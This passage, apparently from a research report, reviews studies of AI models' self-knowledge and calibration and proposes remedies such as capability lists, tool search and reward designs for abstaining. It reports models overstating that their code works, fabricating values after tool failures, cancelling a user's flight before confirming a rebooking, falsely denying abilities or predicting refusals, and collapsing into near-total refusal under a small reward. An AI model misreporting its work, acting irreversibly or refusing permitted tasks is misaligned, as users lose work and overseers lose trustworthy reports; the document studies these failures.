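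A model may not follow its developer's written aims. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's tests before the October update, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole document, so a model could score well and still often say "I can't" when it means "I won't".

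## How well models predict their own success

A model can be honest about whether it can do a task and still be wrong, because it has misjudged the task. Most of the evidence on how well models make this judgment comes from programming, where automatic tests can check whether the code works. In those experiments, models succeed much less often than they predict.

Barkan and colleagues published three such experiments in December 2025. The simplest used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. Each model stated its chance of solving a task, then attempted the task separately.

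Every model overestimated its success rate. Most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they went on to solve, so their discrimination was better than chance. Stronger Llama and GPT models were no less overconfident than weaker ones, and their discrimination was no better. The Claude models improved with capability, and each was less overconfident than the next weaker one, but most still had worse discrimination than several Llama and GPT models.

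### Nine contracts for a dollar each

In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. For each contract, it estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation so the model could learn from them. The instructions said that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

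Each model could solve half the tasks it was offered. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, as would declining every one. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would earn $4.50 over the nine contracts, or 50 cents per contract. The researchers ran 512 sequences for each model, which covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

Only some of the models learned. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned roughly nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model lowered its average estimate of its chance of success to the correct 50%, although each had failed half of the tasks it attempted.

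The extra profit came mainly from accepting fewer contracts, since the models became only slightly better at telling tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't. An invented example shows how a model can make bad choices that are sensible given its estimates. Suppose it can solve half the tasks, and it gives a 90% estimate to every task it can solve and 80% to every task it can't. These estimates separate the two groups perfectly, but even at 80%, a contract seems to be worth 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = 60 cents, so the model accepts everything and makes no profit. If it accepted only contracts rated above 85%, it would earn the full 50 cents per contract offered with the same estimates.

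Barkan and colleagues checked whether the models' choices fit their estimates by looking for a threshold above which each model accepted and below which it declined. They let the threshold vary with how much money the model had made so far. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

The thresholds also show how much a model avoids risk. At the threshold, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so *p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*), where *p* is the threshold, *w* is the profit so far and *u*(*w*) is how much the model values that profit. If we set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, a model that has made no money yet and needs a 70% chance of success before it accepts has *u*(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. It treats losing a dollar as about 2.3 times as bad as gaining a dollar is good.

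All the models avoided risk to some degree, which partly offset their overconfidence. This also explains why Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts when its estimates dropped slightly. Many of its estimates had apparently been just above the threshold for accepting a contract.

The evidence that the models acted on their estimates is somewhat weaker than the close fit suggests. Each model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, in the same reply, so writing the number could itself have influenced the decision. The researchers also picked the thresholds that best matched the decisions, then measured the match on those same decisions. A model that accepted almost everything would fit almost any low threshold. Even so, the estimates were clearly too high, and better decision rules alone would not have corrected them.

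### Estimates during the work

An agent might judge its chances better once it has started work. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent has to fix in existing projects. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, could make up to 70 tool calls per problem. Each model estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its solution.

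Most of the estimates did not improve along the way, though the researchers had expected them to. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better in their final estimates than in their first. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination, or ability to tell problems they would solve from problems they would fail. Their confidence then rose gradually on the problems they would fail, perhaps because an agent on the wrong track still finds files, makes edits and produces other signs of progress, and discrimination fell below its starting level. Several Sonnet models discriminated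 much better when they looked back at their submitted solution.

### Reviews of finished work

Kaddour and colleagues found similar overconfidence in February 2026 on 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes 107 lines of code on average. A new agent, built on the same model that had attempted the problem, estimated the chance of success. One version saw only the problem and the project's files, another reviewed the finished fix, and a third reviewed the fix with instructions to look for bugs.

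| | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after review | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. With 100 problems, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate runs from about 26% to 45%, far below the predicted 73%. All nine sets of forecasts in the table also had higher (worse) Brier scores than the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% would score. They ranged from 0.26 for Claude's bug-search forecasts to 0.77 for the forecasts Gemini made before the work.

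A forecast before the work corresponds to "I can fix this", and a forecast after review to "I fixed it". Both kinds were far too optimistic, so a user should not take either statement from these models at face value. Underestimates were much rarer. Across all models and methods, agents gave themselves at least a 70% chance of success in 62% of the cases where they failed, but less than a 30% chance in only 11% of the cases where they succeeded.

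Asking the agent to look for bugs lowered its average estimate of success by 12 to 15 percentage points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The agent looking for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the missing data, and the fix had failed.

Telling a model to look for faults can lower its estimates of success for good and bad work alike. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on working fixes and 12 points on broken ones, about the same effect as subtracting 12 points from every estimate. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on working fixes and 18 on broken ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops on broken fixes may mean that these two models found real bugs, but the difference was not statistically significant for either. Looking for faults also raised the cost of a review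 from $0.23 to $0.52.

The evidence on discrimination is too imprecise to rank the methods. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than after an ordinary review, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. But the 95% intervals for Claude Opus 4.5 overlap heavily, at 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after review, and both include the chance level of 0.5.

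Favoring one's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. In a smaller test with 25 problems, GPT-5.2-Codex's average confidence was 74% for its own fixes and 51% for Gemini's, but Gemini was more confident in GPT's fixes (91%) than in its own (72%).

Kaddour and colleagues also had agents judge work that was a quarter, half or three quarters complete. The agents became less confident as the work went on, whereas Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models had become more confident. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, which was below its actual success rate. It fell slightly more on problems the agent would solve than on those it would fail. One likely reason is that the Sonnet models were judging their own work as they did it, while Kaddour and colleagues' agents were inspecting someone else's unfinished work for signs of confusion. The way a question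 is framed can apparently make a model too confident or too doubtful without making it better informed.

### A test where confidence was too low

An informal experiment in 2026 produced the opposite error. A Claude user with no formal research background gave Claude Opus 4.5 twelve multiplication problems to solve without code, ranging from a pair of three-digit numbers to a pair of 14-digit numbers. Claude estimated its chance of success at 92% for three digits, 40% for five, 3% for seven, and under 0.5% for eight or more.

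When asked to solve the 12 problems without further instructions, Claude solved the first four and gave up on the rest. The user then said that another copy of Claude had solved all 12, and told Claude to make a full effort, solve each problem by two methods, and resolve any disagreement between them. This time Claude solved all 12, including those it had given itself less than a 1% chance of solving.

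This doesn't quite show that the estimates were wrong, because they came with a plain request, and on that request Claude did fail the problems with seven or more digits. It succeeded after a prompt that required more work and a second method. The clearest underestimate is for the six-digit problem, which Claude gave itself a 15% chance of solving and then solved without this help, but one success at 15% is not very surprising.

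Small differences in accuracy at each step can also greatly change the chance of a correct answer. Multiplying two 14-digit numbers by the usual school method takes 196 single-digit multiplications, plus additions. If each multiplication is right 99% of the time, the chance that all are right is 14%. At 99.9%, it is 82%. A model that checks its work could therefore go from probable failure to probable success without learning any new arithmetic.

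The user ran each test only four times, discarded one result as an outlier and averaged the other three, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Claude's estimate for a nine-digit problem also varied, from about 0.1% when the user only asked for an estimate to 15–25% when the user said Claude would have to prove it. The user saw similar underconfidence in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, but those models often gave answers without showing steps and may have run code.

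*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) reports another case of models underrating themselves. The researchers asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, and to include the correct answer. A small Llama model chose "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might say Berlin. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a question about which fruits are true berries. Both models answered their own questions correctly. The task was hard to satisfy, though, because a model that can supply the correct answer probably knows it. Ezra and colleagues point out that a model could have avoided this problem, for example by asking for the original order of a shuffled list, but none did.

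### Why a model might err in both directions

A model may overestimate its success at fixing software yet deny functions it has, as described in earlier sections, because questions about the two call for different information. "Can you fix this bug?" comes with a description of the bug, which may resemble many solved problems in the model's training text. "Can you make an image?" is about the product, and the model may answer it with a learned disclaimer.

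The results of *Strangers to Themselves* suggest that models may also be describing the reputation of AI systems in general. Text about AI often describes language models as good at coding and bad at long multiplication. A model that repeated those views would be overconfident about difficult code and underconfident about multiplication. It could also deny having an image tool because older chatbots had none. This is a guess, but it would explain all three errors without assuming that models are generally overconfident or underconfident.

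The choice of tasks could explain part of the contrast. Kaddour and colleagues' models solved between 22% and 35% of the problems, which left much more room to overestimate success than to underestimate it. A model that always predicted a 70% chance of success would look overconfident on those problems and underconfident on a set it solved 95% of the time. Task choice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Barkan and colleagues cite a study in which difficulty affected models' calibration less than people's.

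Researchers could test this directly by asking one model to estimate, as a percentage, its chance of solving each of a set of coding problems, multiplying numbers of various lengths, and using each of the chatbot's features, then comparing every estimate with its actual performance. If AI's reputation influences the estimates, the errors should reflect what people commonly write about AI, even among tasks that are equally hard for the model.

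### Comparisons with people

People misjudge their own abilities too, and it is unclear whether models are worse at judging theirs. Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment on trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's did, or better.

AwarenessBench (Li et al., 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people (engineers, PhD students and high-school students) on 153 questions, and the results seem to favor people. The best model scored 66.8 overall, almost the same as the engineers' average of 66.7, but the median model scored 57.9. On self-awareness, even the lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 50.6%. On metacognition, which covers judgments about one's own thinking, the gap was 18.1%.

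These gaps are weak evidence about whether people or models know their own abilities better. Of the four self-awareness tests, Li and colleagues dropped two that made no sense for people. On a third, recognizing one's own writing, they gave people a score of 100% after a pilot. That left one test, on the limits of one's knowledge. The metacognition score includes a questionnaire on which people and models rate their own self-knowledge. Li and colleagues treat a higher rating as evidence of more self-knowledge, so a model that falsely claimed to know itself well would gain points.

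AwarenessBench also includes no models newer than GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kaddour and colleagues tested newer models, but those are no longer their developers' latest either. Newer Claude models may well be less overconfident if the trend in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment has continued. But the Llama and GPT results suggest that models that are better at coding aren't necessarily better at predicting their own success.

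### Judging the task or judging oneself

A model's forecast of its own success can be useful even if it uses no information about that model. Some programming tasks are hard for almost every model, so a model could forecast fairly well by judging the task's difficulty. Another model could then make the same forecast just as well.

Barkan and colleagues' contracts can't separate these explanations. To give every model the same mix of successes and failures, they used 271 tasks that all the models they had at the time could solve and 193 that all of them failed. (They adjusted the set slightly for two later models.) GPT-4.1 could therefore have forecast Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results as easily as its own.

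Kaddour and colleagues also found that, before starting work, all three models made the same pass-or-fail forecast on 87% of problems. Only 13% of these shared forecasts were right. Much of the agreement was probably shared optimism, since Gemini predicted success almost every time.

A model may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioral record lacks. To test for this, researchers train two models, A and B, on the same examples of what A does, then have both predict what A will do in new cases. If A relies only on the examples, B should predict A's behavior equally well. If A does better, it may be using internal information that B can't access. Researchers also need to swap the roles, because A might simply be the stronger model.

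Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test on small details of behavior. In one example, they gave a model the start of a sentence, "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second character of the completion it would give. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They also asked models whether their next number would be even, or whether they would choose the option that brings in more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

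Before training, the models did about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer. After 30,000 training examples, each model predicted its own behavior better than another model could. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

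In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating a memorized self-description.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reports the requested detail. This would explain why the advantage disappeared with longer outputs. Models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether their movie review would be positive. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own changes with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

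These results are about predicting behavior, and success is harder to predict. A model that silently works out its answer can use it to predict what it would say, but not whether the answer is correct, a distinction Binder and colleagues also make. Most real tasks, such as repairing a program over 70 tool calls, are far too long to work through silently first.

Later studies of behavior have mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its other answers better than explanations from different models that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each predicted the other's behavior as well as its own. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also reports no clear evidence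 of introspection when models judged whether sentences were grammatical.

### Tests that concern abilities

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model predicts its own success better than another model does. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer a multiple-choice exam question correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. The researchers found the same pattern in other models and when models weren't trained to make these predictions. They concluded that models have little or no special knowledge of whether they will be right.

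The two percentages are weak evidence of which model better predicts when Llama will be correct. Llama answers 78.3% of the exam's questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would score about as well as either model. AUROC would be a better comparison because it doesn't reward constant guesses.

When both models could see Llama's answers, Qwen judged them more accurately than Llama did, presumably because Qwen knows more of the correct answers. A user who wants to check an answer may therefore do better to ask a stronger model than to ask the one that gave it.

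*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests can hide a real but small advantage that models have in predicting their own success. If two models get the same questions right, any signal in one model that predicts its own success also predicts the other's. The three models tested, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, agreed in this way on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions. On the full question sets, a model's internal activity generally predicted its success no better than another model's internal activity did.

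The researchers then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, a model's own activity now had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant in all nine comparisons. On math problems, it still had none. This makes sense if two models of similar strength have memorized different facts but find the same kinds of math difficult.

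In their experiment, a separate program read the model's activity and predicted its success, so the model itself might still state the wrong confidence. This is still the best evidence here that a model has some private information about its own success, at least on factual questions. The experiment provides no evidence that this extends to writing software, where models were so overconfident.

Ezra and colleagues also gave models groups of four exam questions, with the answers, and asked them to rank the questions by how difficult they would be for the model. Large models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and small ones about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Models with and without reasoning did equally well.

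However, the ranking mostly tested how well the models predicted the length of their answers, rather than whether they would be correct. A question counted as harder if the model got it wrong or, when two answers were both right, if it wrote more to get there. The reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly and their counterparts 80%. If their errors were independent, they would have answered both questions correctly in about 78% and 64% of pairs, and in those pairs only length determined which question counted as harder. The researchers also didn't ask one model to rank questions for another, so the result isn't evidence of privileged access.

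Their test of refusals is closer to the denials that users complain about. Each of 15 models predicted whether it would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some not, and then received the requests in separate conversations. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting that they would refuse requests they then answered. The test measures willingness rather than ability, but a user would see much the same reversal. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time, worse than guessing, although replies in the wrong format also counted as errors.

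### Reports on internal states

The most direct experiments on introspection test whether models notice changes to their internal activity, rather than whether they know their own abilities. Lindsey added patterns of activity to Claude models while they were running and asked whether they noticed an "injected thought". To make a pattern for text in capital letters, for example, Lindsey recorded the activity that such text produces and subtracted the activity that ordinary text produces. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an unexpected thought about loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the answer.

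The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, reported the planted thought only about 20% of the time, even when Lindsey added the pattern at the best place and strength. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may make up other details in their reports. The experiment shows that an internal state can sometimes affect what a model says about itself. A model that can report a planted thought about shouting may still be unable to tell whether its code will work or whether its product can make images.

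*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives some reason to think that training to refuse can hide accurate self-reports. The researchers repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma 3 27B, then removed a direction in the model's activity associated with refusals. The model then detected 63.8% of the planted patterns, up from 10.8%, but it also reported a pattern in 7.3% of the trials without one, up from zero. The researchers suspect that models learn in post-training to deny having thoughts, and that this also suppresses true reports.

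Post-training can also help models detect patterns accurately. Before it, Gemma reported noticing a pattern about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, accurate detection first appeared after a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The experiment is worth repeating with questions about tools. If removing the refusal direction made a model report an image tool it had, but not claim one it lacked, learned refusals would be a likely cause of its false denials.

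## How the errors can be reduced

The best remedy for a wrong answer about abilities depends on its cause. If a chatbot denies having an image tool because nothing in its input mentions one, the operator can add the missing information. If the information is there but the model repeats an old disclaimer, it may need a rule to try the tool first, or further training. If the model misjudges how hard a task is, it needs better estimates of its chance of success, which a list of its tools won't provide.

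### Listing the assistant's abilities

The simplest remedy is to list the assistant's abilities in the system prompt. A list written by hand goes out of date when the product changes, so it is safer to have a program generate the list from the current settings at the start of each conversation.

xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, published a template of this kind in 2025. A Chinese developer page, *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习*, reproduces it. The line about searching the web appears only if search is on, and the line about memory only if memory is on. The program even chooses between "tap" and "click" in the directions for deleting a memory, depending on the user's device. Such a template should also say when a feature is off, because a model that finds no mention of memory has to answer from its training text.

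*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for one of Anthropic's models, lists the company's products and then states that "Claude's product knowledge ends here". It tells Claude to say it doesn't know and give the address of the support site if a user asks about message limits or prices. This makes Claude less helpful on those questions, but less likely to invent an answer.

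The prompt also lists features that users can switch on, such as web search and file creation, but not which ones are on in the current conversation. A model that read only this text might offer to create a file for a user who had turned file creation off. Other parts of Claude's input probably supply the missing information. Willison (2026) notes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic's published prompts leave out the tool descriptions. When asked to list its tools, Claude named 23. In a later post, Willison quotes Claude as saying that its input also contains instructions for whichever features are enabled. That account comes from the model, but it describes text the model can read, so it deserves more trust than a chatbot's explanation of its own motives. Outsiders can't fully check it, because Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the company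 publishes only the version for some chats with web search off.

In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic also tells the model that the user may have switched models during the conversation, so earlier messages that name a different model may be accurate. Anthropic redirects some requests from its Fable 5 models to Opus 5 as a safety measure, and the prompt explains this in case the user is confused. Both notes could help Opus 5 explain why one model answered "I can't" and another then did the task.

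### Looking up the answer

An assistant can also consult the product's documentation before it answers, as Replit's agent has been able to do since August 2025. *Claude Opus 4.7*, a web page comparing versions of Claude's system prompt, reproduces an instruction for Claude to respond to questions about Anthropic's products by saying that it needed to search for current information, then searching the company's documentation before answering.

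A later version contradicts itself. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) says Claude can search the pages about Claude Tag, a version of Claude for the messaging service Slack, and then states that Claude "has no documentation access". The prompt Anthropic publishes is for chats without web search, so the statement about searching is probably wrong in those chats. If a user asks about Claude Tag, Claude might promise a search it cannot run.

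Looking up documentation takes extra time and fails if the documentation is out of date. Documentation also describes the product in general, so an assistant that had read all of Replit's help pages would still need to know the user's plan to say how far back a restore can go.

An assistant may also need to look up its own tools. Tool descriptions take up space in the model's input, and Anthropic reports seeing them use 134,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes an alternative, in which the developer leaves most tools out of the prompt and the model searches for them when needed. The model then sees only some of its tools, so it may deny an ability that depends on one it can't see.

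Anthropic added a rule against this mistake to Claude's prompt in April 2026. Willison reports that the rule lets Claude say "I don't have access to X" only after a tool search has found no match. The search can still miss a tool, because it matches words in tool names and descriptions, which may be vague, and by default it returns at most five results. Anthropic's *tool search* suggests that developers list the categories of available tools in the system prompt, so the model has some idea of what to search for. The published prompts don't report how often Claude follows the rule or how many false denials it prevents.

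### Trying before denying

When an action takes little effort and is easy to undo, an assistant can try it instead of predicting whether it will work. For example, it can call the image tool and report what happened. This is also why OpenAI advises users to ask for the action itself. A rule of trying first should counteract learned disclaimers too, because the model has to write a tool request before it can write a denial.

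Attempting a task can do damage. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Leading models canceled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed, so they left the user without a flight and reported that the rebooking had failed.

Of the 541 tools in one benchmark, 365 only look something up or check it, while the other 176 change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. As a rule of thumb, an assistant can use the read-only tools before it says what it can do, but it needs a forecast of success or the user's permission before it uses a tool that changes something.

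The chance of success an agent needs before it should try a task depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent could try to move a user to a window seat, which is worth $50 to her, but failing would lose her the flight, which would cost her $400. If *p* is the chance of success, trying is worthwhile only if *p* × 50 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 400, which means *p* must be above 89%. An agent that estimates 90% when its real chance is 60% will go ahead, and the user will lose $130 on average.

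An agent may also be unsure because the request is vague, and it should then ask a question. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents give two numbers at each step, one for their confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request seemed. If the second number reached a threshold, the agent asked the user to clarify. In a simulated household where half the requests lacked a necessary detail, these agents' F1 score, which penalizes both missed and needless questions, was 73% higher than that of agents that gave only a confidence figure. The method needs only a prompt, so it works with commercial models whose internals the operator can't access.

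Trying first can also replace a false denial with a false claim, if the tool fails and the model makes up the missing result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents stated values their tools had not returned. The study kept the same harmless prompts throughout and varied only the tool's output.

A clear refusal from a search tool can reduce wrong answers in some models. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents unanswerable questions and a search tool that either returned irrelevant passages or explicitly refused. For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the refusal raised the share of questions they declined from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. An instruction in the prompt raised the share declined only to 32.3%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the instruction worked better than the refusal, raising the share declined from 1.4%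 to 17.3%, compared with 3.2% for the refusal. An operator who replaced Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 5.5 and relied on the same error message would lose most of its benefit.

### Correcting the estimates

If an assistant needs a forecast and its forecasts are usually too high, the operator can correct them from past results. Suppose a model has attempted 100 tasks:

| Model's estimate | Tasks | Passed | Corrected estimate |
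|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 70% | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The model's estimates add up to 82 expected passes, but it passed 42 tasks. Recalibration, which replaces each estimate with the pass rate in its row, lowers the ECE from 0.40 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.39 to 0.23. The AUROC stays at 0.60 because recalibration doesn't change which tasks have the higher estimate. A user now knows that "90%" from this model means a 50% chance of passing, but she still can't tell which 30 of the 60 tasks with that estimate will fail.

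The correction requires graded results, and small samples make it imprecise. With 30 passes in 60 tasks, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 62%. The operator also needs a separate program to replace the chatbot's figure with the corrected one. Otherwise, the chatbot will keep telling users "90%".

Recalibration can make estimates worse after a model is updated. If a new version's estimate for the first group of tasks is still 90% but it now passes 75% of them, the raw estimate is 15 percentage points too high, while the estimate adjusted with the old correction is 25 points too low.

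### Training a model to give up

Developers often give a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess then never scores lower than a refusal, so this reward doesn't train the model to refuse.

Rewarding a model for refusing can make it refuse almost everything. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), search agents that received a reward of just 0.05 for each refusal refused 99.9% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, refusing gives a higher average reward only when the chance of answering correctly is below 5%. The agents had started this training from scratch, though, and may have settled on the easy reward before they learned to answer well. Agents with some preparatory training did not collapse like this. With larger refusal rewards, a larger share of the answers they gave were correct, but they got far fewer questions right overall.

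Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had better results in *Knowing When to Quit*. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It needs no outside knowledge, a program can check the answer, and giving the player more numbers makes it harder.

The researchers first tested five models on puzzles with three to eight numbers. The models practically never gave up unless the prompt encouraged them to, even though Qwen3-8B got more than 65% of the eight-number puzzles wrong. Most failures were plausible solutions with a hidden mistake, such as using the same number twice.

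Encouraging the models to admit defeat helped only partly. A puzzle counted as solvable for Qwen3-32B if the model got it right in more than half of its attempts. Under this prompt, the model answered puzzles it couldn't solve in 20% of cases and refused puzzles it could solve in 3.4%. Both errors were more common on harder puzzles. Among the hardest, it refused only about 30% of the puzzles it couldn't solve and about 10% of those it could. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that control robots. Prompting made them decline much more often, but they still acted confidently in many cases where they should have stopped.

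Guan and colleagues then trained two models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is higher than the reward for refusing only when *p* is above 50%.

A model that almost never refuses has few chances to learn that refusing gets a higher reward than failing. For every failed attempt, the researchers therefore created a second version that kept the reasoning but replaced the final answer with an apology and a summary of how far the model had got. They gave this version a reward of 0, so the model could learn that a refusal is better than a wrong answer after the same unsuccessful reasoning.

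They trained only on Countdown and used Sudoku to see whether the effect carried over:

| | Solved | Refused | Wrong answers among unsolved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen3-8B | 59.7% → 61.0% | 13.9% → 37.2% | 65.5% → 7.0% |
| Countdown, Qwen3-14B | 63.3% → 67.3% | 7.9% → 32.5% | 78.6% → 1.0% |
| Sudoku, Qwen3-8B | 46.9% → 46.3% | 10.6% → 36.6% | 89.4% → 43.0% |
| Sudoku, Qwen3-14B | 50.8% → 44.9% | 18.6% → 38.9% | 80.5% → 36.0% |

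When trained with the new reward but without the rewritten failures, the 8B model still gave a wrong answer to 99% of the Countdown puzzles it didn't solve, and the 14B model to 23%. Training on fixed examples of correct answers and proper refusals worked fairly well on Countdown, but models trained this way refused at least 90% of Sudoku puzzles and solved none.

The 14B model's success rate on Sudoku puzzles also fell by about 6 percentage points after the researchers' own training, so some of its new refusals probably replaced correct answers. On general mathematics and science questions, the 8B model lost less than two points of accuracy and wrote shorter answers.

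These models refuse after trying, so the results don't show that they can predict failure in advance. A refusal can also mislead users about the task even when it accurately describes what the model could do. In one published example, the trained model answers that it could not reach 151 from eight numbers, although a solution exists. A user who concluded that the puzzle was impossible would be wrong, much like a Replit customer who concluded that a feature didn't exist because the agent had no information about it.

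A tester can check whether a model's refusals are selective by making it attempt the tasks it declines. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) did this with a model that had learned to decline many tasks, by blocking the words that began its refusals. The model failed 86% of the tasks it would have declined, compared with 58% of all tasks. Its refusals were therefore much better than random, but about one in seven was a false denial.

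### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can reward accurate confidence estimates instead of refusals. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give each answer with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward was *c* − (*q* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being correct. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if it is correct and *q*² if it is wrong, so the expected reward is

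*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, *q*. It is zero when *q* equals *p*, the model's true chance of being right, and lowers the expected score otherwise, so the model scores highest on average by stating *p*. If *p* is 0.6, stating 60% confidence gives an expected score of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27.

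An honest model's expected reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also earns most by giving the answer that is most likely to be correct. Some other penalties for bad estimates would remove this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest model with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it would earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

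Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Compared with training that rewarded only correct answers, the new reward cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. Unlike recalibration, it also improved discrimination, raising the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. On six other sets of questions, the AUROC was almost as high, at 0.68, but the ECE was 0.21, which is still large, though less than half the 0.46 of the model trained only for correctness.

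The trained model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, which lengthened its replies from 92 tokens to 249. Without the analysis, replies averaged 113 tokens and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09. Asking the other model for the same analysis, without the new reward, lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training can improve a model's calibration while making its confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training on examples of calibrated answers cut calibration error (ECE) on unfamiliar tasks from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC, which measures that separation, from 0.66 to 0.61. One obstacle is that models tend to reuse a few confidence values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that right and wrong answers shared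 these values even after calibration training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training the answer and the confidence separately improved calibration in both Llama and Qwen models while accuracy held up.

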